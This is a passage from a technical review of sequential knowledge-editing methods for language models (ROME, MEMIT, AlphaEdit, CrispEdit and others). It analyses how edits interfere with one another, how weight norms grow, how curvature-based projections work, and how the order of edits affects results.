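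Hu and colleagues also used ROME to edit GPT-J until it forgot a set of unrelated facts, and the model's confidence in those facts fell as the edits accumulated. Both growth laws predict this decline. Guo's measurements on Llama-2 7B fit independent disturbances less well, because the model lost 42% of the tested facts after only 50 ROME edits. With an overlap of 0.0077, 50 independent edits would shift a value by about 5% of one edit's change, and 50 aligned edits would shift it by about 39%. A few unusually large edits could also explain such a fast loss.

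### Superimposed noise

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaEdit*, derived which part of the accumulated disturbance can grow linearly. Let $a_i$ be the fraction of edit $i$'s change $\delta_i$ that reaches the key of edit $e$. For ROME, this is the overlap coefficient. They define the superimposed noise at that key as

$$\Big\lVert\sum_i a_i\delta_i\Big\rVert^2-\lVert a_e\delta_e\rVert^2=\sum_{i\neq e}a_i^2\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2+\sum_{i\neq j}a_ia_j\,(\delta_i\cdot\delta_j).$$

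After $n$ edits, the sum of squares has $n$ terms, which on its own makes the length of the disturbance grow as $\sqrt{n}$. The sum over pairs has about $n^2$ terms, so if they are positive on average, the length grows linearly with $n$.

This definition overstates the error in an edited fact because it also counts the disturbances from edits before $e$, which $\delta_e$ already corrects for.

In tests on GPT-2 XL and Llama-3-8B, efficacy fell as the average noise rose, gradually at first and then steeply once the noise passed a threshold. This pattern is expected if each answer stays intact until the disturbance exceeds its decoding margin. On GPT-2 XL, the average of $a_i$ over pairs of different edits was much smaller with AlphaEdit than with MEMIT, but AlphaEdit's efficacy still declined over a long sequence. Cao and colleagues therefore examined the other factor, the overlap between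 the value changes.

DeltaEdit checks how far earlier edits have already moved the output at the new key. If the shift exceeds a threshold, which the method adjusts as editing proceeds, it restricts the search for the new value to directions orthogonal to the accumulated changes. This removes terms from the sum over pairs but leaves the sum of squares unchanged, so it can reduce linear growth to square-root growth but cannot stop it. The method blocks at most three quarters of the output dimensions, or 3,072 of the 4,096 in Llama-3-8B, and beyond that limit it drops the weakest directions from the blocked set.

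Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, the later version of the study, that DeltaEdit improved editing performance by 16.8% over the strongest competing method. The total noise alone doesn't show which of the two growth laws holds, but this improvement suggests that the disturbances were partly aligned. If the terms in the sum over pairs had already cancelled, making the changes orthogonal should have helped little.

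### A component that all edits share

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, identified one source of alignment. They studied editors that compute each update from a value gradient, the direction in which the layer's output would have to move to change the loss fastest. They write this gradient as

$$g_i=\mu+\zeta_i ,$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all edits and $\zeta_i$ is specific to edit $i$ and averages zero. Every update contains the shared part $\mu$, which therefore accumulates linearly wherever the keys overlap positively. The specific parts can cancel.

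Several recent editors subtract a running estimate of $\mu$ from each gradient and rescale the result by its running spread. Ma and colleagues call this step lifelong normalization. They prove that the shared part of the update shrinks as the estimate of $\mu$ improves, that the average squared size of an update stays bounded, and that the updates for unrelated edits become orthogonal on average. The proof assumes that the distribution of gradients changes more and more slowly as editing proceeds. The true distribution can't be observed, but the running estimates did change more and more slowly.

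The clearest evidence is the cosine similarity between consecutive updates during 20,000 edits to GPT-J. It stayed close to zero in the two normalized editors examined, UltraEdit and the new StableEdit, but was far from zero in both without the normalization, as it was in ordinary fine-tuning. Unnormalized edits were therefore not independent, which supports something closer to linear growth for this family of methods.

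Ma and colleagues also removed normalization from StableEdit, which reduced efficacy on Mistral-7B from 78.9% to 39.1%. They describe this as a collapse, but the unedited model also scored 39.1%, and the scores for paraphrases and unrelated facts returned almost exactly to their unedited values. The edits had stopped working, probably because the updates were too small without rescaling, so this result does not show that normalization prevents interference.

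With normalization, earlier edits can help later ones. Ma and colleagues evaluated the second half of a sequence of edits with and without the first half, and the later edits succeeded more often when the earlier ones had come first. They attribute this to better estimates of the mean and spread, so StableEdit starts with a warm-up set of edits. It also fully whitens the gradients instead of rescaling each entry separately.

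They made 20,000 edits in batches of 100 to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ZsRE and on UltraEditBench, a larger question set built from Wikidata:

| Method | ZsRE, efficacy (%) | ZsRE, specificity (%) | UltraEditBench, efficacy (%) | UltraEditBench, specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 36.8 | 38.9 | 27.3 | 27.2 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.1 | 26.3 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| UltraEdit | 90.1 | 49.5 | 85.7 | 68.7 |
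| StableEdit | 90.6 | 48.2 | 88.9 | 69.1 |

After 500,000 edits from another Wikidata benchmark, StableEdit still had an efficacy of 72.4% on the same model. There were about 35 times as many edits as entries in a key, so the edited keys could not all have been linearly independent. Many edits still worked even though their keys overlapped, which is consistent with the theorems showing that a matrix can store far more facts than its keys have dimensions.

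The specificity scores rose well above those of the unedited model, so they must reflect more than preservation. Thousands of edits in the same question format may have taught the model how to answer such questions. Normalization is not enough by itself, since MEND and MALMEN both include it and both scored below 5% on ZsRE after 20,000 edits. Ma and colleagues attribute these low scores to the two methods' auxiliary networks, whose training does not match a model that keeps changing.

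### Testing the claim about superposition

A ROME edit can disturb other stored values only if their keys overlap with the edited key, which Hu and colleagues call superposition. Calling this overlap the fundamental reason for failure is a stronger claim, because it suggests that overlap determines how many edits a model can take before it fails. But DeltaEdit and lifelong normalization increase that number by changing the value side of the update. Four other explanations for failure are the size of the edits, the growth of the weights, damage to important directions in the matrix, and badly chosen target values.

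### Overfitting makes each disturbance larger

*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul et al., 2025) found that editors make models far too confident in new facts. Unedited Llama-3-8B assigned an average probability of 0.49 to the right answers to CounterFact prompts. After an edit, the new answer had an average probability of 0.77 with MEMIT, 0.75 with AlphaEdit and 0.99 with EMMET, a version of ROME that handles batches of edits.

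The excess arises because the search for the new value keeps raising the new answer's probability after that answer has become the most probable one, which makes $\delta$ larger than necessary. Gupta and colleagues instead stop the search as soon as the new answer ranks first in all the contexts used for it. This also reduced the time per edit by 39% to 76%.

Early stopping doesn't change the keys, so it tests whether key overlap alone explains the damage. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, it raised AlphaEdit's efficacy from 72.7% to 88.4% and its specificity from 52.9% to 56.5%. The number of edits a model can withstand therefore also depends on how large the edits are. Overfitting amplifies the effect of overlap by making $\delta$ larger, but the output for another key changes by $p\,\delta$, so a larger $\delta$ does no harm there if $p$ is zero.

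A smaller $\delta$ also gives the new fact a smaller margin, so stopping early can lower efficacy when interference is mild. On GPT-2 XL, stopping early reduced MEMIT's efficacy from 94.0% to 91.4%, though it raised specificity from 57.9% to 61.7%.

### Growth of the edited matrix

Gupta and colleagues also measured the norm of the edited matrices, which is the square root of the sum of their squared entries. Over 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, it grew to about twice its original value with AlphaEdit and to more than ten times with MEMIT. The outputs of the edited layers grew too. Before editing, the eighth layer's MLP contributed about 1% of the combined length of all the vectors that the model's layers add together. Its share rose to 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT. Together, the layers that MEMIT edited reached 85%. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking" because the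 edited layers outweigh the others, which helps the model produce the new facts but removes information that other tasks need.

Some growth in the norm is unavoidable. The squared norm after an update is

$$\lVert W+\Delta\rVert^2=\lVert W\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta\rVert^2+2\langle W,\Delta\rangle ,$$

where $\langle W,\Delta\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. An update unrelated to $W$ makes this last term close to zero, so the norm rises. Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, observed the same rise when Llama-2 7B trained on 20 billion further tokens of Python code, and during ordinary fine-tuning. It did no harm there, which they attribute to all the matrices growing together. During editing, a few matrices grow while the rest of the model stays fixed.

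The larger outputs result from key overlap. Gupta and colleagues measured the layers' contributions on ordinary Wikipedia text. However large the weight change, an edit affects the output only for keys that overlap with its own, so the outputs on Wikipedia could grow only because the edits' keys overlapped with those of ordinary text. Norm growth therefore largely measures accumulated interference, although an oversized output can cause further damage by dominating the input to later layers.

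To limit the growth, Gupta and colleagues added a penalty on the weight change to MEMIT's objective, which gives the update

$$\Delta=R\,K_1^{T}\,(\lambda_pK_0K_0^{T}+K_1K_1^{T}+\lambda_nI)^{-1}.$$

Their method ENCORE combines this penalty with early stopping. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, made in batches of 100, the results were:

| Method | Efficacy (%) | Generalisation (%) | Specificity (%) |
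|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 |
| MEMIT with early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 |
| MEMIT with the norm penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 |
| ENCORE | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 |

The penalty accounts for most of the gain, but this does not show that the norm is the cause. Adding $\lambda_nI$ inside the inverse also changes the overlap coefficients, or how strongly an edit responds to every other key.

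The penalty alone preserved far more facts but left the model's text about as repetitive as plain MEMIT did. Early stopping alone made the text much more varied. ENCORE kept the average score on six language tasks close to that of the unedited model throughout the 10,000 edits. However, its specificity was 60.1%, almost 30 points below the 89.5% that other studies measured on this model before editing. The phrase "without model degradation" in the paper's title therefore holds for general tasks but not for neighbouring facts.

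### A few edits can do much of the damage

Growth laws assume that edits are of similar size, which is not always true with ROME. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *WilKE*, made 1,024 edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, one at a time, and tracked the norm of the edited layer. Most edits raised the norm slightly, but a few caused sudden jumps, and by the end it was hundreds of times its original value. The same edits caused jumps when the order changed, and even when each was made alone on an unedited model.

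Hu and colleagues attribute the jumps to the choice of layer. Some facts appear to come from an earlier layer than the one ROME always edits, and changing them in the wrong layer takes an extreme update. When the team removed these edits from the sequence, the norm grew far less, but it still rose steadily and performance still declined. According to *DeltaEdit*, other researchers traced collapse under sequential ROME to its use of two types of key vector. Either fault can make a model collapse early, even when typical keys overlap very little. A collapse after a few hundred ROME edits is therefore poor evidence for any particular law of how interference accumulates.

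### Damage to the dominant directions of the matrix

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, looked for the parts of a matrix that general abilities depend on. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple mappings:

$$W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{T}.$$

Each mapping takes the component of the key along one direction $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and writes the result along one direction $u_i$ of the output. The $v_i$ are mutually orthogonal, and so are the $u_i$. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the MLP matrices of Llama-3-8B from only the largest mappings. With mappings whose singular values made up 5% of the total, the model recovered about 62.6% of its original score on a set of language tasks.

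They then added random changes of equal size to different parts of the spectrum. Changes that responded to the input directions of the largest mappings caused sharp losses, while changes in the weakest 30% of the spectrum had little effect. Finally, they made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds. Performance held up for about ten rounds and had almost entirely collapsed by the twentieth, when the dominant singular vectors were nearly orthogonal to the original ones.

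Aligned edits would produce this kind of rotation. Suppose 2,000 edits each add a rank-one matrix of norm one. If the matrices are identical, their sum has one nonzero singular value, 2,000, which can easily exceed the largest singular value of $W$. If they are orthogonal in both their input and output directions, the sum has 2,000 singular values of one, and the dominant mappings of $W$ may survive. A few abnormally large edits could also account for the largest singular values of the edited matrix.

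It is unclear whether this damage comes before the decline in performance. Performance began to fall after round 10, but the overall similarity between the original and edited dominant parts dropped sharply only after about round 15, although individual vectors had started to rotate earlier.

Zhang and colleagues' method, REVIVE, expresses each update in terms of the singular directions of the original matrix and deletes every component that involves a dominant input or output direction. With this filter, MEMIT still had an efficacy of 83.5% on ZsRE after 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, while plain MEMIT degraded rapidly over the same sequence.

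On the input side, REVIVE works much like AlphaEdit, except that it selects the protected directions from the weights instead of from sampled keys. The sensitivity of the dominant directions may reflect key overlap. A change that responds to $v_i$ alters the output for a key in proportion to that key's component along $v_i$, regardless of $\sigma_i$. If ordinary keys have large components along the dominant directions, changes there will affect more text. One could test this by perturbing directions that have large singular values but that ordinary keys have only small components along. If such changes did little harm, key overlap would explain the sensitivity better than the size of the singular values.

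### Choosing target values that overlap less

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, place part of the problem in the target values. If two edits have the form $\Delta_a=\delta_a\beta_a^{T}$ and $\Delta_b=\delta_b\beta_b^{T}$, where the vectors $\beta$ depend only on the keys and $C$, then

$$\langle\Delta_a,\Delta_b\rangle=(\delta_a\cdot\delta_b)\,(\beta_a\cdot\beta_b).$$

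The interaction between two weight changes equals their overlap on the value side multiplied by their overlap on the key side. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that orthogonal value changes make the two weight changes orthogonal, even if the keys overlap.

Edits with orthogonal weight changes can still interfere with each other. Edit $a$ changes the value at $k_b$ by $(\beta_a\cdot k_b)\,\delta_a$, the key overlap multiplied by the value change, so the disturbance is zero only if the key overlap $\beta_a\cdot k_b$ is zero. Orthogonal value changes slow the accumulation of disturbances by preventing them from adding up in one direction, but they don't remove any individual disturbance.

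An editor usually computes each target value separately, so the search for one cannot take the others into account. Chen and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the change $\delta$, which pushes most entries towards zero. They expect sparse changes to have fewer nonzero entries in common. If two changes each had 100 nonzero entries out of 4,096, placed at random, they would have only 2.4 in common on average.

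Whether sparsity helps depends on the signs of the entries. For random signs and changes of fixed length, the typical cosine is $1/\sqrt{4096}\approx0.016$ whether the vectors are sparse or dense, because sparse vectors share fewer nonzero entries but those entries are larger. If all the entries have the same sign and size, however, two dense vectors have a cosine of 1 and two sparse ones average 0.024. Sparsity therefore helps most when edits share a component, as long as the penalty does not select the same few entries for every edit. The penalty may also shorten $\delta$, which would reduce interference in the same way as early stopping.

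Chen and colleagues report substantial gains over MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made all 2,000 edits in one batch, so their results concern competition between simultaneous edits and don't show how the method performs over a long sequence of edits.

### Why protecting earlier edits protects general ability

In *BetaEdit*, Liu and colleagues also compare MEMIT with and without protection for earlier edits. With it, the update for edit $t$ is

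$$\Delta_t=r_tk_t^{T}\Big(k_tk_t^{T}+\sum_{s<t}k_sk_s^{T}+\lambda_1K_0K_0^{T}\Big)^{-1},$$

where $r_t$ is the change the edit needs. Plain MEMIT omits the sum over earlier keys.

The extra term helps earlier edits survive, as expected. It also preserved the model's score on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, during 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, even though none of the added keys came from that test. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a smaller total weight change. Without the term, successive edits reuse the same key directions, and their updates pile up there. The term makes each new update rely more on the parts of its key that earlier edits have not used. The output for any key $x$ can move by at most the norm of the total weight change times the length of $x$, so a smaller total change also limits the damage to ordinary text.

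Their theorem states that, after two or more edits, the total weight change has a smaller norm with protection than without it. It assumes that the edits do not conflict, so $\langle\Delta_i,\Delta_j\rangle\ge0$ for every pair. This is meant to exclude edits that cancel, such as moving the capital of France to London and back to Paris, but it excludes much more, because about half of all pairs of independent edits would have a slightly negative product. The theorem therefore describes edits that are at least weakly aligned. Liu and colleagues support the assumption by pointing to the steady growth of AlphaEdit's leakage, but independent edits would also make leakage grow on average, though more slowly.

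The assumption is also not sufficient. For example, suppose an earlier edit has key $(1,0)$ and a new one has key $(1,\,0.5)$, and each needs a change of $+1$ in a single output number. If $\lambda_1K_0K_0^{T}$ is the identity matrix, protection reduces the norm of the total weight change from 0.97 to 0.84, consistent with the theorem. If it is 0.01 times the identity, protection increases the norm from 1.83 to 2.12, although the edits do not conflict in either case. The keys are close together, so to leave the earlier value alone, the new edit must use the small component that distinguishes them, which takes a larger weight change. The theorem needs a further condition, such as a strong enough penalty for disturbing old facts.

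The penalty is strong in practice, and the measured norms matched the theorem's prediction. Over the 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the total weight change stayed smaller with protection than without it, and the gap widened as edits accumulated.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether any stronger restraint would have the same effect. One control replaced the keys of earlier edits with an equal number of keys from the subjects of randomly chosen edits. Another doubled $\lambda_1$ from 15,000 to 30,000, and a third kept only the largest entries of each update. All three slowed the growth of the weights somewhat but notably reduced efficacy. The random keys restrain each update without matching the facts that need protection, so that comparison shows most clearly that the benefit depends on protecting the particular keys that earlier edits used.

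As the sequence grows, this protection leaves fewer free directions for later edits, which may be why MEMIT had collapsed on Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 10,000 edits even with the protection.

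## From one layer to the whole network

If an edit changes none of the edited layer's outputs on a text, it cannot change the model's predictions for that text, because every later layer receives the same input as before. An edit that does change those outputs can still leave the predictions the same, because later layers can be insensitive to the change or compensate for it. Later layers can also amplify a small change into a large one.

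### What later layers do with a disturbance

A disturbance that raises the scores of all possible next tokens equally leaves their probabilities unchanged. Later layers can also make up for lost information. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which disabling one layer of a transformer led later layers to contribute more, which partly restored the original output.

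Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, found the opposite effect after single ROME edits to GPT-J. Specificity fell only from 82.4% to 79.5% on the usual questions about neighbouring subjects, but from 62.0% to 30.4% when the edited statement came before such a question. It fell from 79.7% to 11.9% on questions about other properties of the edited subject, such as the colour of the Eiffel Tower after an edit to its location.

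The prompts in both harder tests contain the edited subject, whose value has to change, so protecting other keys cannot preserve the answers to these prompts. Those answers stay the same only if later layers ignore the new value when it is irrelevant. Wang and colleagues found that some attention heads in the middle and upper layers attended too strongly to the edited subject. Restoring the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers reduced the probability of the edit's answer by 54.0% in one test and 89.6% in the other.

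AlphaEdit computes its projection from a finite sample of keys, as Sugawara and Okada note, so an edit can still affect a new text if that text produces a key with a component the projection does not protect.

### Conditions on the model's outputs

The whole-network version of the condition concerns the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. If an edit adds $\Delta$ to one matrix, the scores for an input $x$ change, to first order, by

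$$\sum_t B_{x,t}\,\Delta\,k_{x,t},$$

where $k_{x,t}$ is the key at token $t$ and $B_{x,t}$ contains the derivatives of the scores with respect to the layer's output at that token. The first-order condition is that this sum is zero for every preserved input, apart from an equal shift of all scores. A change with $\Delta k_{x,t}=0$ everywhere satisfies it. So does a change that later layers do not respond to, or one whose effects at different tokens cancel.

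The extra freedom is useful only if later layers respond differently to different inputs. Suppose each input has one key, $B$ is the same for all inputs, and the preserved keys span the key space. Then $B\Delta k=0$ for every preserved key implies $B\Delta=0$, so the edited fact cannot change. Now suppose $B$ differs between inputs. Let the preserved keys be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, let the edited key be $(1,1)$, and let each value have two entries. If later layers use only the first entry for the preserved inputs and only the second for the edited one, an editor can change the edited answer through the second entry without changing a preserved answer, even though no lossless edit of the matrix exists.

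To measure larger changes, let $\theta$ contain all the weights that an editor may alter. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its average over the preserved inputs is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\Vert\,p_{\theta+\Delta\theta})\big]\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{T}G\,\Delta\theta,\qquad G=\mathbb{E}_x\big[J_x^{T}H_xJ_x\big].$$

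$J_x$ contains the derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights, and $H_x$ measures how sensitive the probabilities are to the scores. The first-order term is zero because the divergence is at its minimum when the weights are unchanged. The matrix $G$ is the curvature of the preservation loss, and the second-order condition requires an edit to stay in directions where this curvature is low. The expression is zero exactly when the first-order condition holds for every preserved input.

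Confident predictions contribute less curvature. With two possible answers, the sensitivity to their logit difference is $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of the first answer. This is 0.25 at $q=0.5$ and about 0.01 at $q=0.99$. A large decoding margin therefore makes a fact less sensitive to small changes, as it does in the single-layer theory.

### CrispEdit's constraint and projection

Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, turn the second-order condition into an editing method. They minimize the loss on the new facts, subject to a limit on how far the model's behaviour may move on a set of reference texts. A limit on the ordinary loss would have a first-order term unless training had reached a minimum, which language-model training usually does not. They therefore use a Bregman divergence, which subtracts that term:

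$$\ell(z')-\ell(z)-\nabla\ell(z)\cdot(z'-z).$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the scores before and after the edit, and $\ell$ is the loss. For the standard language-modelling loss, this expression equals the KL divergence above, so its curvature is $G$.

Computing $G$ directly is impossible at this scale. A single MLP output matrix in Llama-3-8B has 58.7 million entries, so its curvature matrix would have about $3.4\times10^{15}$. CrispEdit uses an established approximation called K-FAC, which replaces each layer's part of $G$ with two much smaller matrices:

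$$G_{\text{layer}}\approx A\otimes S,\qquad A=\mathbb{E}[kk^{T}],\qquad S=\mathbb{E}[gg^{T}].$$

The vector $g$ is the gradient of the log-probability of a prediction with respect to the layer's output. $A$ is ROME's matrix $C$, scaled as an average. $S$ captures which output directions affect predictions, which ROME leaves out. $A$ and $S$ together have about 222 million entries.

Let $a_j$ be an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu_j$, and $s_i$ an eigenvector of $S$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. A weight change $s_ia_j^{T}$ changes the output along $s_i$ for keys with a component along $a_j$, and its estimated curvature is $\lambda_i\mu_j$. At each training step, CrispEdit splits the gradient for the new facts into these components. It removes the highest-curvature components that together account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and updates the weights with the rest.

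Many low-curvature directions can remain even if the keys span the whole space. Suppose that $A$ and $S$ each have the eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0.01. The curvatures are the nine products of these eigenvalues. None is zero, but the largest is 10,000 and accounts for 98% of the total. Deleting the component in that direction leaves eight directions for editing. A direction can have low curvature because few keys use it, because later layers hardly respond to it, or both.

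K-FAC averages keys and gradients separately, so it loses useful information about which keys occur with which gradients. In the example with keys $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, an edit was possible only because later layers read different entries for different inputs. Separate averages can hide such differences.

The projection also does not strictly keep the edit within the allowed directions. CrispEdit trains with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's update separately, and Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CurvDelta* that this rescaling can move a projected update outside those directions. Their method instead writes the weight change as $P_{\text{out}}\,\Delta\,P_{\text{in}}$, with a fixed projector on each side, so the change stays within the allowed directions under any optimizer. Under the K-FAC approximation, a layer's preservation loss is then at most half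 the product of the highest allowed curvature and the squared norm of the change.

### Comparison with AlphaEdit's null space

Ikram and colleagues prove that any change in the exact null space of the preserved keys has zero curvature, because it does not change the layer's outputs for those keys. They conclude that AlphaEdit is more restrictive than CrispEdit. But the proof assumes an exact null space, and AlphaEdit uses an approximate one whose size depends on the cut-off.

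On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, *FisherEdit* found that AlphaEdit's default projector was nearly the identity matrix. It blocked only a few dozen of the 14,336 directions, and removing it hardly changed the editing scores over most of the range of penalties tested. Weakening the penalty on the weight change made AlphaEdit collapse, and a stricter cut-off improved specificity but reduced efficacy. AlphaEdit's weaknesses in this model therefore do not come from a shortage of available directions. Other models can have such a shortage. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) reports a 12-layer model in which one layer had no directions below the usual cut-off of 0.02, so the experimenters raised the cut-off to 0.1.

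*FisherEdit*'s method uses curvature without a projection. It estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight and penalizes changes to sensitive weights more heavily. On CounterFact with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its specificity was 75.7%, compared with 73.3% for AlphaEdit, and the two methods had nearly the same efficacy.

### CrispEdit's results

Ikram and colleagues first tested the idea on a small image classifier, for which they could compute the exact curvature. After the network had learned handwritten digits, they trained it to classify clothing. Projections based on curvature preserved digit recognition better than a projection based only on the layers' inputs, and K-FAC came close to the exact calculation.

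They then edited five layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 3,000 facts at a time. To check the edits, they let the model write an answer and had another language model judge it. The table shows their results on CounterFact, together with scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. CrispEdit-Seq is the sequential version, which edits in batches of 100. The specificity scores come from a separate test that compares given answers:

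| Method | New answer correct (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.2 | 69.5 | 73.5 | 89.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.3 | 67.4 | 18.0 | 47.9 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 49.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 74.9 | 47.4 | 37.5 | 69.1 |
| CrispEdit | 79.4 | 69.3 | 76.5 | 55.2 |
| CrispEdit-Seq | 66.5 | 67.9 | 73.0 | 52.3 |

These prompts began with an instruction to answer the question. Without that instruction, CrispEdit's success rate was 38.4%, below AlphaEdit's 50.5%. The apparent gain on GSM8K is within the margin of error, since the test used only 200 problems.

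CrispEdit preserved general abilities far better than AlphaEdit, but it did more damage to neighbouring facts. Specificity fell by 34 points, to not far above chance. The claim that capability loss stays below 1% on average covers only the general tests.

The method scaled well on ZsRE. After 10,000 edits, 77.4% of the new answers were correct and the MMLU score was 68.5%, while AlphaEdit had collapsed on both measures. Results were weaker on the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, where 3,000 ZsRE edits lowered the MMLU score from 61.9% to 57.8% and the score on an instruction-following test from 48.3% to 32.8%.

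### Why a low average can hide lost facts

A limit on the average divergence still allows large changes to individual predictions. If the average over 10,000 inputs is at most 0.001, a single input can have a divergence of 10, which is more than enough to reduce the probability of a right answer from 0.9 to 0.0001. The limit provides no guarantee for facts outside the reference set.

In tests with 3,000 ZsRE edits, 100 reference samples were enough for CrispEdit to keep GSM8K accuracy at 75.0%, compared with 50.0% without any projection. Because 100 samples can contain only a tiny fraction of what the model knows, this result suggests that CrispEdit mainly protects abilities shared by many texts.

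There is also evidence that individual facts depend on directions with low average curvature. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* that each memorized example has high curvature in a different direction, so the curvature in any one of these directions is low when averaged over many examples. A mechanism that many inputs share keeps a high average curvature.

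Researchers removed low-curvature components from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. The model retained 95% to 106% of its original scores on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions that came with a source text, but only 74% to 86% on questions it had to answer from memory. Accuracy on rarely mentioned relations, such as which person runs a company, fell by as much as 78%, while accuracy on common relations hardly changed.

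CrispEdit writes new facts into the same kind of directions that Merullo and colleagues removed, which could explain its low specificity. The evidence is indirect, because the two studies changed different matrices in different models, and deleting components is cruder than editing. To protect individual facts, an editor would have to limit the divergence for each one separately, and each limit would leave less room for new edits.

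### Edits that work through attention

According to Holmov and colleagues, ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts without erasing them. They edited GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and looked for a fixed set of weights in the edited matrix that would reverse many different edits if set to zero. For each combination of model and method, they selected these weights using 3,000 CounterFact edits and tested them on other edits. Setting 4.5% to 15.3% of a matrix's weights to zero made the old answer once again more probable than the new one in 68% to 82% of the unseen edits.

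To see how the edits worked, Holmov and colleagues measured how much each layer added to the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised the edited layer's contribution from 0.13 to 4.55. Attention in later layers then added much more to the new answer than it had to the old one, while the later MLP layers changed little. Setting the selected weights to zero removed most of the extra contribution from attention. When those weights were already zero during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits succeed by making the model attend too much to the edited subject.

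The recovery of old answers is well supported, but the role of excessive attention is less certain. Attention normally carries information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt, so an edit that strengthens the signal at the subject increases attention's contribution even if the attention weights stay the same. Wang and colleagues measured the weights and found that they did shift. But when they added a penalty to limit the shift, specificity improved greatly and edit success fell by only 0.19%. If most edits depended on excessive attention, success should have fallen much further.

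Prompts alone can also bring back an old fact. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes a method that adds a prefix to the prompt of a MEMIT-edited model. With the prefix, the edit contributes less and support for the original answer reappears in the later layers. The study does not establish why, but the prefix may change the subject's key so that the edit has less effect on it.

A ROME edit makes the matrix return the new value for the edited key, but other layers and tokens can still support the old answer. The new value has to outweigh that support, which may require a larger change $\delta$ and so cause more interference wherever keys overlap. Even an edit that is lossless for every preserved fact could leave the old fact recoverable.

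### Why the order of edits matters

The result of sequential edits depends on their order, even in a single layer. In the earlier example with three keys, setting the value at $(1,0)$ to 1 and then the value at $(0,1)$ to 1 left them at 0.25 and 1. The reverse order left them at 1 and 0.25. If the two keys had zero overlap, the order would make no difference.

When edits affect several layers, they also change the keys that reach the later ones. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (July 2026), Schessl tested successive edits with engram ablation, a method that estimates which part of the weights serves a concept and reduces that part. It erases facts and does not write new ones. Its inventors had proposed that such edits would give the same result in any order.

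Schessl erased facts about the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre in both orders, in three models with 0.5 to 1.1 billion weights. The two orders produced weights that differed by 81% to 100% of the size of the combined edit. For the Eiffel Tower and the programming language Python, which have less in common, the difference was 47% to 68%. In Qwen3-0.6B, the order also affected a fact about the Colosseum that neither edit targeted. Its answer's average probability per token was about 43% after one order and 0.15% after the other.

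Erased facts partly returned in two of the models. In Qwen2-0.5B, the loss on the Eiffel Tower fact rose from 0.05 to 8.91 when the fact was erased, then fell to 4.85 after two unrelated erasures. A loss of 4.85 still corresponds to a probability below 1% per token, so the fact was far from restored.

The keys of facts that Schessl had not erased also changed. In all three models, their second-moment matrices moved further from the originals with each erasure. An editor who computes $C$ or the K-FAC matrices only once therefore relies on increasingly outdated measurements. CrispEdit-Seq adds measurements from each new batch of edits but does not recompute those for the original reference texts.

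Schessl's study covered only six concepts, with one editing strength and one run per test. After three erasures, the edited weights had changed by 31% to 81%, which is probably too much for first- or second-order approximations to be reliable. The results show that the order of edits can matter a great deal, but it may matter less for ROME or MEMIT edits to larger models.

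## Models built so that facts can be changed separately

Every editor described so far works with the memory and keys that ordinary training produced. A designer can instead change how the model stores facts by rebuilding the whole memory after each revision, training the model to use directions that are closer to orthogonal, or keeping each edit in a separate store.

### Replacing the whole MLP

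Garcia and colleagues also edited their one-layer transformer for sentences about books and authors. They replaced its MLP with a new one that held the revised facts, a method they call MLP swapping. The original MLP stored 16,384 pairs, such as *1984* and George Orwell. They trained it first and kept it fixed while they trained the rest of the transformer. A much smaller module learned the sentence patterns, and a learned gate mixed its output with the MLP's. They therefore knew where the facts were stored before they edited any of them.

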